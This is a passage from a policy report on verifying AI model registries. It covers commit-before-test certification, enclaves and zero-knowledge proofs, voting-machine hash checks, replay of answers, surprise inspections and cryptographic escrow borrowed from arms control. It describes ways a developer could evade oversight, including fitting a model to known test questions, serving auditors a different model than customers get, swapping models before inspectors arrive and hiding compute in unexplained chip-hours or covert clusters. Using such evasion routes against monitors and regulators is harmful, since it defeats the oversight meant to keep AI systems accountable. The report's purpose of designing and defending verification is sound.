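| Show that a figure in the file is within a published range | Feasible on an ordinary computer | Feasible |
| Score 10,000 questions with one-word answers | Probably feasible for several thousand dollars, but nobody has done it with a model this large | Feasible for about $86 |
| Test an agent on a task of several hundred thousand tokens | Not yet feasible. FlashProve's windows have 1,024 tokens, and Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 | Feasible if both sides approve the program |
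| Retrain the model to see whether its safeguards come off | Not feasible, at about 1,000 times the cost of the retraining | Feasible |
| Show that the weights came from the listed training data | Not feasible | Possible only if the developer did all the training in enclaves |

Grading can add to the computation a proof requires. A program can mark multiple-choice answers in a few steps, but auditors often use a second language model to grade long answers, and the developer would have to prove that model's calculations too. An enclave can run the second model after the first without this extra proof.

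An enclave is therefore the practical choice today for most tests of a model this size. Proofs make sense for a few important claims that people may want to check many years later, when nobody can be sure who has had access to the machine or its keys.

The developer has to know the questions to compute a proof, but an enclave can keep them secret from the developer even after the test.

### Commit before drawing the questions

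A certificate can be valid and still mislead. In July 2026, Luck and colleagues found that when a developer already knew the test data, its model could be certified at over 99 percent accuracy yet score under 30 percent on fresh data of the same kind. A stronger proof or a more secure chip would not prevent this, because the certified score is correct for the test data.

The paper's remedy is to fix the order of events. The developer first commits to its model. The auditor then draws test questions at random, independently of the model and its training data. Finally, the developer proves how the committed model did on those questions. The paper also reviews nine published certification schemes and finds six at least partly vulnerable. For schemes that hide both the model and its training data, the most important check was whether the developer had to commit before seeing the test.

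If a model is fixed before the developer sees the auditor's questions, a random sample of questions gives a good estimate of the model's true error rate on all the questions the auditor might ask. If the developer sees the sample first, it can fit the model to those questions, and the error rate on the sample may no longer be close to the true rate. Opinion polls depend on the same principle. A poll of 1,000 people can be used to estimate a country's opinion because the pollster chose them at random, but not if a candidate could choose them or pay each of them after seeing the list.

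For n fresh questions, the chance that the error rate in the test differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most

2 × e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 questions drawn at random and δ = 0.02, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most about 0.07 percent. Suppose the auditor wants a true error rate of no more than 5 percent. It adds δ as a margin and passes any model that gets at most 7 percent of the questions wrong, or 700. A model that meets the 5 percent standard will almost always pass, and one with a true error rate above 9 percent will almost always fail. A model between 5 and 9 percent may pass or fail. To halve the margin, the auditor needs 40,000 questions, and the computation needed for a proof rises roughly in proportion.

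Much smaller tests can catch an extreme case. A model that is right only 30 percent of the time has less than a one in 10^38 chance of answering 93 of 100 fresh questions correctly.

The public log can show when the developer committed to its model, and a random value published afterwards can select the questions, but the developer must not have seen the list they come from. The auditor could write 100,000 questions, keep them secret and publish a commitment to them. After the developer has committed to its model, the random value selects 10,000 of them. This prevents the developer from preparing for those questions and the auditor from choosing easier or harder ones depending on whether it likes the developer.

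The auditor shouldn't reuse those 10,000 questions if the developer has seen them, because the developer could train its next model on them before committing to it. Luck and colleagues think a secure audit is unlikely if it relies on public test data, or on old test data that the developer has largely learned. In the example, the auditor has enough questions for ten tests. If each question cost $5 to write, one test would use up $50,000 worth of questions, far more than the cost of the proof.

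An enclave can keep the questions usable for longer, as long as the program releases only the score and the auditor keeps the questions confidential. A developer could still submit hundreds of slightly different models and use the scores to find out which changes helped on those particular questions, so the auditor should replace them from time to time.

Repeated attempts are a problem even if each one uses new questions. A model with a true error rate just above 9 percent has at most a 0.07 percent chance of passing any one attempt. If the developer submitted 1,000 such models, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 49 percent. A registry should therefore limit the number of attempts and list every attempt in the public record, including failures.

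A certificate also applies only to the kind of questions in the test. A model that does well on medical exam questions may do badly on messages from worried patients. Rare failures are particularly hard to measure. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 fresh requests, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.03 percent. A service that handles 100 million similar requests a day could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers in that time.

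Luck and colleagues' remedy doesn't carry over easily to claims about training, such as a claim that the developer protected the privacy of people in its data, because the developer chooses the training data, whereas the auditor can choose the test questions. They suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate key, and that the developer could then prove that every record has a valid signature from a different person. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop every kind of manipulation.

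## Checking that the model in use is the registered one

A certificate for a committed model is of little use to customers if the developer runs a different model. County election officials in the United States have a similar problem. Their voting machines run proprietary software, and they have to make sure it is the version that a laboratory tested.

### How counties check voting machines

The Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, certifies voting systems and keeps copies of their source code and finished programs. Its *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* explains how an accredited laboratory makes the official copy.

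1. The laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source code. It gets ready-made software, such as the operating system, from trusted outside sources and checks its hashes.
2. It wipes a computer completely and puts the reviewed code on it. The manufacturer may watch, but the laboratory controls the machine.
3. It confirms by hash that the code hasn't changed since the review, then compiles it, which means turning it into programs that a computer can run.
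4. It installs the programs on the voting hardware, hashes every file and tests that configuration.

A county later extracts the software from its own machines, hashes it and compares the results with these reference hashes.

An AI regulator can't make a trusted build of a large model, because the equivalent of compiling is training, which can take months and would probably not produce the same weights twice. Instead, the regulator has to get its reference by recomputing the root from the developer's copy of the finished files.

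In July 2025, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) watched Benton County, Washington, check its system. The county got the reference hashes from the EAC and compared them on a computer that didn't come from the manufacturer. The EAC's *Benton County Elections Department, WA Hash Verification Project Report* (2026) found no discrepancies. But the county hashed only two servers, and not its two scanning laptops or its ballot-marking device, which it planned to add before the 2026 primary.

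A later review in Cochise County, Arizona, covered more machines. All 23 of the county's polling-place scanners matched, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026). The manufacturer, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), trained the county's staff but didn't touch the equipment. Both counties had agreed to take part, so the results don't show how often machines match elsewhere.

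### What Texas found in 2020

ES&S had a problem with the same kind of check five years earlier. Brian Mechler, a technical examiner for Texas, was testing one of its systems and forgot to copy the list of reference hashes to the drive. The ES&S tool still reported that the software matched. Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, traced the fault to a few lines of code. The tool compared two lists using diff, a common program that prints differences on one channel and error messages on another. The tool read only the first channel. With one list missing, diff printed an error but no differences, so the tool treated the lists as identical.

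Diff also returns a number when it finishes: 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. The tool could have avoided the error by reading that number. The scripts for all the system's scanners and voting devices had the same bug.

The check on the computers that manage elections had a different weakness. The county made its own reference hashes just after installation and used them for every later check, so if the installer had loaded the wrong program, that program would have passed every time.

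Mechler also reported that ES&S employees, rather than the county, had sometimes run the hash check, which he called a conflict of interest at best. In Zero Day's *Voting’s Hash Problem*, an ES&S spokeswoman disputed this, saying that counties had always done the hash check and that the company's technicians only confirmed the installed version by another method. However, Appel and Greenhalgh, in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, cite an ES&S sales contract that voided the warranty unless the company did the acceptance testing (the checks a customer makes on delivery), which in Texas includes hashing.

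Some machines did fail the hash check. When technicians updated one model of ballot-marking device from a USB stick, the update left behind an old image file with a copyright date, so the file's hash was wrong. *Additional Examiner Questions* (Pinney, 2020), a collection of emails and letters from the Texas secretary of state's office, includes the explanation from ES&S, which wrote that the result was "still considered a match" if this image was the only file that differed. Eighteen Texas counties had devices updated this way, and neither the EAC nor Texas had certified the method.

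The image was probably harmless. A laboratory compared the two versions of the software, found no other difference and saw no effect on how the device worked. But the laboratory had not examined each county's machines. Officials who had learned to ignore a mismatch in that file could not tell an old image from a malicious one, a situation Mechler compared to a bank robber knowing which camera is broken.

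The EAC approved the update method in October 2020 as a change too small to matter. According to WhoWhatWhy's *Election Assistance Commission Investigated ES&S Voting Systems*, one laboratory's reports included sensible instructions for handling the mismatch: counties should compare the image's hash with a list of known older versions and reinstall everything if the hash wasn't listed. The EAC forwarded the reports to the states without mentioning these instructions.

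### The advice from 2008

Twelve years earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had warned about such tools in *Elections* (2008), which advised the EAC to set up an accessible store of certified software and to develop procedures and criteria for evaluating manufacturers' comparison tools. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. In 2012 an EAC official said the agency would keep the software in a locked, fireproof safe at its offices and ship copies on request, because its budget was small and the outside stores it had considered were inadequate. The agency had received only one request for comparison software since 2008.

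The EAC required laboratories to confirm that each tool worked as its manufacturer intended, but it set no standard tests. A laboratory that followed the manufacturer's instructions would always supply the reference list, so it would never see what happens when the list is missing.

Texas tightened its rules after the 2020 findings, and officials now have to check a sample of machines for every election. In *Hash Validation Procedures for Logic and Accuracy Testing*, Ingram (2022) told them to get the reference hashes from the state or the EAC and not to use a comparison tool from the vendor. In *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.2.0.0*, Mechler (2022) found that a newer ES&S system's tool properly warned about missing files and that the check on the management computers used the laboratory's hashes. But that check still ran on the computer under examination.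 Appel and Greenhalgh point out that an attacker who can replace the voting software can also replace the program that reports its hash.

The rule about vendors' tools has since become less clear in practice. The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a training course for county officials, lists ES&S's pre-written commands among the ways to compare hashes. It also gives the legal sample size as ten devices of each type or 5 percent, whichever is fewer. A county with 60 ballot-marking devices would therefore check three. If somebody had altered six of the 60, a random sample of three would miss all six about 72 percent of the time.

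### Rules for a registry's checker

Neither the person who runs the check nor the people who wrote the tool should work for the developer. The tool should run on the regulator's computer and take the reference root from the public log. The developer can explain how to export the files, since it knows its system best, but an inspector should watch the export.

The tool also has to make failures obvious. It should display "not checked" by default and change to "match" only after it has read and hashed every item on the list and found that each hash has the expected value. If a file is missing, the list is empty or the tool crashes, "not checked" should stay on the screen in large letters.

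Someone then has to test the tool with files it should reject. A registry could publish a set of such tests and repeat them before each inspection.

| What the tester supplies | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The registered files and the right reference list | Match |
| The same files with one bit changed | Mismatch, with the name of the altered piece |
| The right files and no reference list | Not checked |
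| An empty folder and an empty list | Not checked |
| The right files and last year's list | Mismatch |
| All the files except one | Not checked, with the name of the missing file |

Finally, the registry should have no list of mismatches that inspectors may ignore. A developer with a good reason to run a slightly different file can register that version with its own hash, and an inspector can then check for an exact match. Under this rule, ES&S would have had to register the older image before anyone installed it, and a malicious image would still have failed the check.

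### When the customer can't hash the model

A customer of a hosted AI model can't hash the model, because the customer only sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. With a voting machine, a county can take the software out and hash it.

The customer can check the answers for signs of a swap. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama, a family of downloadable models, gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Such tests have become cheap. *API-TAIL* (2026) sends 200 requests, for which the service charges less than 16 cents, and measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. This requires a copy of the claimed model, so only the developer or a regulator with access could run the test for a confidential model.

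An honest company can also fail such a test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that a new system prompt or a different setting for choosing words can change the same model's answers a lot. *CertClaim* (2026) describes the same problem with tests that compare a service with only one configuration of the claimed model. API-TAIL tries to allow for this by looking for individual answers that remain unusual under many settings. Its result is still a statistical judgment about behaviour, and a model with a few altered weights could easily pass. A regulator can use these tests to decide where to look more closely, but it needs stronger evidence to conclude that the registered model produced an answer.

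### An attested server

In an attested server, the model that answers customers runs inside an enclave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as a way to show that the weights and code in use are the ones evaluators tested. For the 2 TB model, it would work like this.

1. When the server starts, the approved program hashes the 30,000 chunks of weights, the tokenizer, the code and the system prompt. The test reports don't need to be on the server, because the program can use their leaf hashes to compute the root.
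2. As in an attested test, the program stops if the root doesn't match the public log. Otherwise it creates an encryption key, which the attestation covers along with the root.
3. The customer's software checks the attestation and encrypts its request with that key. Only the program that loaded the registered model can read the request.

Ordinary customers wouldn't see these steps, just as they don't see a browser check a website's certificate. Software other than the developer's app would also have to do the checking, because the developer could change the app.

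Enclave attestation is practical in 2026 for developers that have the right processors. But it doesn't prevent a developer from sending some customers to servers without enclaves, so the customer's software has to refuse any connection that lacks an attestation. Somebody also has to read the approved program to check that it doesn't forward certain questions to a cheaper model. Physical attacks on the processors are possible too, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

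### A proof with each answer

A zero-knowledge proof attached to an answer would remove the need to trust the processor. But at FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times a normal run, a developer would need roughly that many times the processors to prove every answer.

Proving a sample of answers is more realistic. Suppose the developer signs and stores every answer, and a public random value later selects one in 1,000 for proof. The selection has to come after the answers, or the developer could use the registered model only for those it knew it would have to prove. The extra computing would be about 7 to 9.5 percent, which is optimistic because FlashProve doesn't normally prove whole replies.

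The random-path method that Anchuri and colleagues describe is fast enough to use on every answer. But only inspectors allowed to see the weights could check the results, and they would still miss small changes to the model.

### Surprise inspection

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. An inspector can arrive at a data centre unannounced, pick servers at random and hash the files those servers use.

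Suppose the developer runs 1,000 copies of the model, and 20 of them have the wrong weights. If the inspector checks 50 copies at random, the chance of finding at least one bad copy is about 65 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires checking about 140 copies. Hashing each copy takes nine minutes on sixteen cores, so hashing 140 one after another would take 21 hours, and the inspector would want to hash many at once.

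The visit also has to be a surprise. A server that reads 10 GB a second can load a 2 TB model in under four minutes, so the data centre could swap models while an inspector signs in at reception. The regulator could require the data centre to stop loading models as soon as an inspector arrives, and to log every load in a record it can't edit.

Files on a disk may also differ from the weights in the processors' memory. Serving software often splits and rearranges weights when it loads them, so an inspector can't expect a hash of the memory to match the registered one. The inspector can instead ask the running server some questions before anyone touches it, then load the registered files on a separate machine, ask the same questions and compare the answers. Inspection is practical now and needs no special chips, but it covers only the day of the visit.

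### Replaying answers

Appel and Greenhalgh don't think hashes can protect an election from a capable attacker. They want officials to recount paper ballots, because a recount checks the result without relying on the machine. The closest equivalent for a language model is to give the registered model the same input and see if it produces the same output. Tang's proposal depends on this kind of replay.

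Replay is difficult because a model can give different answers to the same question. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The developer can make this repeatable by recording the random numbers. The rest comes from rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A processor may change the order of its sums depending on how many other customers' requests it is handling. One tiny difference can change which word the software picks, and everything after that word may then be different.

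Serving software can prevent this by fixing the order of the sums. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at normal speed, recomputes it in groups of a fixed size, and goes back whenever the two results differ.

The existing tools don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the special modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, by comparing the scores a model gives every possible next token. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, vLLM's mode gave identical scores every time. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, none of its 90 comparisons matched when the server split the prompt into different pieces. A small difference in scores doesn't always change the chosen token, but it could make an exact replay fail even if the developer is honest.

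Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons, which covered seven models. It has computer-checked proofs that the server's workload doesn't affect the scores, though these rely on some components that the team did not verify. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's special mode, but more slowly than either program's ordinary mode. Nobody has shown the same result for a model with a trillion parameters. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed configuration, so the regulator would need the same software and type of processor as the developer. Determinism alone doesn't show that the server is running the registered model, since a server can run the wrong model and give the same wrong answer every time.

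A regulator can notice most swaps without an exact match. *DiFR* (2025) allows for small numerical differences in the replay. After 300 tokens of output, it rates a model compressed to four bits as more suspicious than the original over 99.9 percent of the time. A replay can also reveal faults that a hash of the weights would miss. *DiFR* mentions a 2025 incident at Anthropic, in which models sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The cause was in the serving system, so the hash could still have matched.

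Outsiders can't replay answers from a confidential model, and they can't always hold its settings constant. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some of the most advanced models don't let users set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. The regulator would have to replay the answers with its own copy of the model or at the developer's site.

The registry could collect the model's answers by buying access through ordinary accounts. If the developer used the wrong model for 0.5 percent of requests, a random sample of 600 answers would include at least one from the wrong model about 95 percent of the time. The accounts and questions should look like any other customer's, so that the developer can't tell which requests are checks. Anchuri and colleagues warn of fairwashing, in which a company gives auditors an unbiased model and everyone else a biased one.

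If the developer disputes a replay, a judge can settle the dispute without repeating the whole calculation. In a protocol from Anchuri and colleagues, two servers that disagree compare their results at the halfway point. If the results match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The servers keep halving the part that contains the error until one step remains, which the judge can check. This takes about 40 rounds for a calculation of a trillion steps. It works only if honest computers get identical results, so it too depends on deterministic inference.

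| Method | Practical in 2026? | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attested server | Yes, with suitable processors and a reviewed program | Servers outside the scheme, and physical attacks on the chips |
| Proof with each answer | No for every answer. Perhaps for a small sample | Answers outside the sample, and any filter outside the proof |
| Surprise inspection | Yes | Every day without a visit |
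| Replay | Yes with a tolerance for rounding. Exact replay works for some smaller models | Answers nobody replays, and very small changes if the tolerance is wide |

For a commercial model, the best combination is probably attested servers for everyday use and monthly replays of a few hundred answers that the regulator buys through ordinary customer accounts. Inspectors could visit when the replays give unexpected results, and occasionally when they don't. To cheat undetected, a developer would have to get past both the attestation and the replays.

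### Updates to the 2 TB model

A voting system may stay the same for years, but a developer might change a hosted model every week. With only McKernon and colleagues' twice-yearly confirmation, many versions would go unrecorded, so the developer in the example needs a quick way to file changes.

| Change | Does the root change? | What the developer should file |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed copy | Not until the developer lists the copy | The copy, the recipe for making it and tests of the copy itself |
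| A fine-tuned version | Yes | A new entry that names the original model, with a full set of new tests |
| A new system prompt | Yes | The new text, and a repeat of the main safety tests |
| A new safety filter | Only if the manifest lists the filter | The filter, and tests of the model and filter together |

If the developer starts using the compressed 500 GB copy without listing it, an attested server will not start, because the root on file still describes the full weights. An honest company could easily make this mistake, since its engineers may think of compression as routine maintenance.

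Fine-tuning usually changes at least some of the 34 million parameters in every chunk, so almost all 30,000 weight leaves will differ. Some developers instead leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. A 2 GB adapter adds only 30 leaves. The number of changed leaves doesn't measure how much the model's behavior changes, and a small adapter can remove a model's safeguards. Both kinds of fine-tuned model need new tests, with questions drawn after the new commitment.

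A company that fine-tunes models for its customers might produce 10,000 adapters a year. Their roots would take up only 320 kB. To avoid revealing how many customers it has, the company could combine each day's roots in one Merkle tree and publish the top value.

A new system prompt changes two of the 30,024 leaves, the one for the prompt and the one for the manifest, which lists the prompt's size. The developer can reuse the other leaves, so it needs only about 30 new hashes to compute the new root. It should give both changed items new salts, so that opening the new prompt later doesn't help anyone guess the old one. It should add any new items at the end of the list, because each leaf includes its item's number and inserting an item in the middle would change every leaf after it.

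Some prompts include the date or the customer's name. The developer should register these prompts as templates with blanks and a rule for filling them in. Otherwise, it would have to file a new root for every conversation.

**New safety filter.** A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that blocks certain requests or answers. The manifest in the example doesn't include one, so the developer could switch its filter off without changing the root. Whether a filter belongs in the entry depends on whether the law registers models or whole systems. But if the public record says the developer tested the model with a filter, the manifest should list the filter either way, because the test results don't apply without it.

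To make a small change to a voting system, a manufacturer files an engineering change order, a laboratory reviews it, and the Election Assistance Commission approves it if the change doesn't materially affect how the system works. That process would be too slow for a developer that has just discovered how attackers are getting past its filter. A registry could let the developer log the new root immediately, start using the stricter filter and send the documents within three days. If the developer wants to loosen the filter, it should test the change first.

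The regulator shouldn't judge whether a change is small by the number of bytes it alters. One new sentence in a system prompt, such as an instruction never to refuse a request, could matter more than recompressing all the weights. The developer can propose that a change is minor and explain why, but every change still gets its own root. The public record should give the times when each version went into use and was withdrawn. Developers often run several versions at once to compare them, so each answer should also carry the root of the version that produced it. The regulator will then know which file to replay if a customer complains six months later.

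## Opening the file in stages and showing that nothing was left out

All these checks work only if the registry lists every model and the developer can and will open a file when somebody needs it, and a commitment doesn't guarantee either condition. Arms-control researchers have worked on both problems, because a state that gives up weapons has to declare all of them and is afraid to declare them all at once.

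### A sealed declaration for North Korea

If North Korea agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, the United States would want a complete list of its weapons, materials and facilities at the start. North Korea would have good reason to refuse, because American planners could use the list to choose bombing targets if the talks collapsed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that North Korea commit to the list without revealing it. The state writes a complete declaration, puts the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes only the root, a hash short enough to write on a piece of paper. It then reveals the entries one site at a time as the talks advance.

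In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) had already explored a sealed inventory of warheads. A state would reveal entries as needed for inspectors to check. The 2019 design adds layered messages and a map grid.

With layered messages, the state can reveal that a site exists before it reveals what is there. For a weapons store, the inner message lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. The outer message gives the basic facts about the site and includes a hash of the inner one:

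inner = salt₁ ‖ inventory

outer = salt₀ ‖ inspectors' random number ‖ type, coordinates, status ‖ H(inner)

The hash of the outer message goes into the tree. The inspectors' number shows that the state made the commitment after they chose that number. Early in the talks, the state opens the outer message, and the inspectors learn that there is a store at those coordinates. They also see H(inner), so the inner message needs its own salt. Shortly before a visit, the state opens the inner message, and the inspectors compare it with what they find.

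### Proving that a place is not on the list

A state can prove that a site is on an ordinary sealed list by opening one entry, but it would have to open every entry to prove that a site is not on it. Philippe and colleagues avoid this by giving every location in the country its own leaf, whether or not anything is there.

They lay a grid over a rectangle that covers North Korea, 6 degrees from north to south and 7 from east to west. With a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, the grid has 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, each a little over a mile from the next north to south and a little under a mile east to west. The point 420 minutes east and 360 minutes south of the top left corner has the coordinates (420, 360). In binary these are 110100100 and 101101000, and joined together they give an 18-bit key:

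110100100101101000

The key gives a path through the tree. At each of 18 levels, a 0 means one branch and a 1 means the other, so each key leads to exactly one leaf. North Korea probably has 100 to 200 sites to declare, so more than 99.8 percent of the leaves would contain a commitment to "nothing". Because each commitment includes a salt, outsiders can't tell the empty leaves from the others.

Suppose American analysts suspect that a tunnel entrance hides a weapons store. They give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens the leaf for that location and provides the 18 hashes that connect it to the root. It can't open a more convenient leaf, because the coordinates determine the path. If the leaf lists a site, both sides wait for the planned inspection. If the leaf contains "nothing", a special inspection has to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. A state that expects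 such challenges has a strong reason to declare everything at the start.

A challenge reveals what the Americans suspect, and North Korea may have to confirm a site earlier than it wanted. A dishonest state could also enter a fictitious site at every grid point and answer every challenge with "declared". To prevent this, the state could commit to the total number of sites and prove that the tree contains no more sites than that, or the agreement could limit how long an inspection can wait.

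### Why inspectors still have to go

A state can write "10 warheads" for a store that has 14, or "nothing" for a factory, and the root will still be valid. Philippe and colleagues therefore combine the escrow with inspections. Under a freeze, the state would agree not to move weapons between sites, and satellites could watch for violations. Inspectors would count the items at each opened site and could attach a unique tag to each one.

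A successful visit is stronger evidence about the sites that are still closed if the site was chosen at random than if the state chose it. Suppose a state declares 150 sites and 15 of the entries are false. If inspectors visit 20 sites at random, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. If the state chooses the order, it can leave those 15 until last, and inspectors will find nothing wrong in the first 135 visits. Philippe and colleagues would prefer random choice for this reason but expect that North Korea might insist on starting with sites already known or less sensitive.

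### The warhead passport

The escrow describes a country at one moment, so Philippe and colleagues suggest renewing it periodically, with each signed commitment covering a hash of the previous one. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, apply the same idea to individual weapons. They build on a proposal in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Everything Counts* (2022) to give each warhead a "passport", a confidential record that grows with every event in the warhead's life.

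Each entry has eleven fields, including the time, location, operation, people responsible and replaceable parts. The last field contains the root of the warhead's previous entry, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. When a warhead moves or goes in for repair, its owner sends the other country a new root and a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty's rules. The other country can't tell which warhead the entry describes or how many warheads there are. In tests, a proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and less than 25 milliseconds to check. At 10,000 updates a day for 30 years, the receiving country would store only about 22 GB.

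At agreed intervals, each side can pick entries and ask the other to open certain fields. Suppose Russia picks an American entry and asks for the location, the operation and the link to the previous entry. It learns that the warhead was undergoing maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. Since the warhead had not been in transport, Russia can also infer that the previous entry, still closed, has the same location. Whoever decides what to open therefore has to consider what the rules let a reader infer about neighbouring entries.

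The passport also has a procedure for honest failures. Perry and Zhukov give the example of a Russian train that must deliver a warhead within 72 to 80 hours but arrives a day late because of a blizzard. Russia can't produce the usual proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and opens the explanation. The United States then accepts the explanation or refers the matter to a joint commission.

The entries come from the inventory systems that both countries already run. Perry and Zhukov argue that these records are probably accurate because a country that kept a false set could lose track of its own weapons. They still expect on-site inspections to complement the system. The center showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but no current treaty could use it. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired without a replacement (Zubenko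 2026, in *A New Strategic Reality*).

A registry could give a model a similar passport, with entries for training, testing, release, updates and retirement. An emergency change to a safety filter could carry an exception flag. Unlike a warhead's history, though, a model's can branch. A developer can fine-tune one model into a hundred others and keep using the original, so a "retired" entry for one branch doesn't show whether the others are still in use. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes commitments along a training run that may help with unlabelled copies. They would let later verifiers link any saved version of the weights to the record geometrically, whereas an ordinary hash matches only an exact copy.

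### What could serve as the map for AI

A developer can exploit the lack of a map in two ways. It could commit to eight different safety plans before a launch and, after an accident, open the one that looks best. All eight commitments would be genuine. The developer could also train a model and never register it.

A grid prevents the trick with the eight plans because each leaf can hold only one plan. If the rules assign the safety plan for Model 4.5 in June to the leaf "Model 4.5, June", the developer has to choose a plan before the accident. The registry must also accept only one root per developer for each period, or the developer could file eight trees.

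To detect unregistered models, the registry needs a list of every place a model could be. One candidate is the list of names a developer uses to serve models to customers. A customer who gets a signed answer from "Model 4.5 Fast" could ask for the leaf with that name. If the leaf contained "nothing", the signed answer would be evidence that the developer was serving an unregistered model, without a special inspection.

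There are too many possible names to give each one a leaf in a tree, but the developer could sort the registered names alphabetically. To prove that "Model 4.7" isn't registered, it would show that "Model 4.6" and "Model 4.8" are next to each other in the list. This reveals two names that the customer didn't ask about. Cryptographers have designed zero-knowledge sets that avoid this leak, and Philippe and colleagues suggest them for maps with too many points.

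Names work only for models that customers can reach. For internal models, the grid could have one leaf for each training cluster (a group of connected AI processors) in each month, even if the cluster was idle. A developer with 40 clusters would need 4,800 leaves for ten years, and a 13-bit key would be enough, with 6 bits for the cluster and 7 for the month. The outer message in each leaf would give the total chip-hours and the number of models trained, and the inner message would list the jobs and the roots of the resulting models.

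Suppose a cluster has 20,000 processors, which gives it 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The developer opens the leaf, and the listed jobs, repairs and idle time add up to 13.6 million, so 800,000 are unexplained. If each processor performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, the gap is enough for about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That is about 1 percent of the 10^26 in New York's definition of a frontier model, but it is more than enough to fine-tune an existing model to remove its safeguards. If all 40 clusters had gaps of this size, the developer could pass 10^26 in a little over two months. The regulator therefore has to add up the gaps as well as check that each one is small.

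The regulator could open a random sample of leaves instead of all of them. In *OVIG*, the checkers randomly choose which parts of a training run to examine, and only after the provider has finished and posted its commitments. A registry could do the same with cluster-months. The developer in the example has 480 cluster-months a year. If it falsified 12 of them and the regulator opened 48 at random, the regulator would have about a 72 percent chance of opening at least one false record.

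### Where the analogy breaks down

The map coordinates covering North Korea are fixed, but a developer can build a new cluster, rent one abroad or invent a new model name. The list of clusters is therefore also a declaration, and it might be incomplete. The regulator needs an independent source for the list, such as sales records for AI chips or contracts with electricity suppliers.

A developer can also copy a model to another country in hours, while a missile base stays where it is or moves slowly enough for satellites to notice. A leaf recording that no model was trained in a cluster in March doesn't rule out somebody running a stolen or unregistered model there in April.

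Inspectors who find an undeclared data centre can't tell by looking whether its computers are training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather, whereas they would recognise a warhead at an undeclared site. They need the computers' records, which the owner may have deleted.

No grid of clusters can cover everything in a confidential file. A failed safety test may take a few minutes on a single server, too little to leave a gap in the accounts if it were left out. For tests, the registry would have to rely on rules that require the developer to log each one before it starts, and on employees who would know if someone broke them.

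### Physical checks behind the grid

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows from nuclear inspections the distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. For AI, it divides completeness into two problems: undeclared work in known data centres, and hidden data centres.

One proposal for known data centres is to install power meters and other sensors. If a cluster uses more electricity than its declared jobs require, or those jobs seem to run unusually slowly, it may also be running undeclared jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check on the cable connecting the data centre to the outside world. A device hashes and timestamps everything that goes in or out, and the operator later has to show that its declared jobs match the recorded traffic. This method does not cover undeclared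 data centres.

To find those, Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings. Looking for one huge building is less useful now that separate data centres can increasingly train a model together. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says. But millions of chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of their locations.

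People are another source of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre needs hardware suppliers and air-conditioning technicians as well as AI researchers, and that interviewing them can reveal facilities missing from a declaration. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Most of the technical methods Baker and colleagues describe still need research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms and groups the search for covert projects separately.

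Nobody yet knows how large a hidden cluster could be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the scale at which detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but says that this figure comes from a single analysis and that the effects of active concealment are very uncertain. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months. A group that stayed just below that size could therefore train what New York would count as a frontier model in only slightly more time.

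A national regulator has an easier job than an arms inspector because it can demand invoices, payrolls and electricity bills, and an employee can report a hidden model without having to flee the country. The regulator has no such powers over a computing cluster abroad.

### When the file opens, and who decides

The developer and the regulator should agree on the conditions for opening the file when the developer submits the entry, before either knows who will benefit. Different events require opening different parts of the file.

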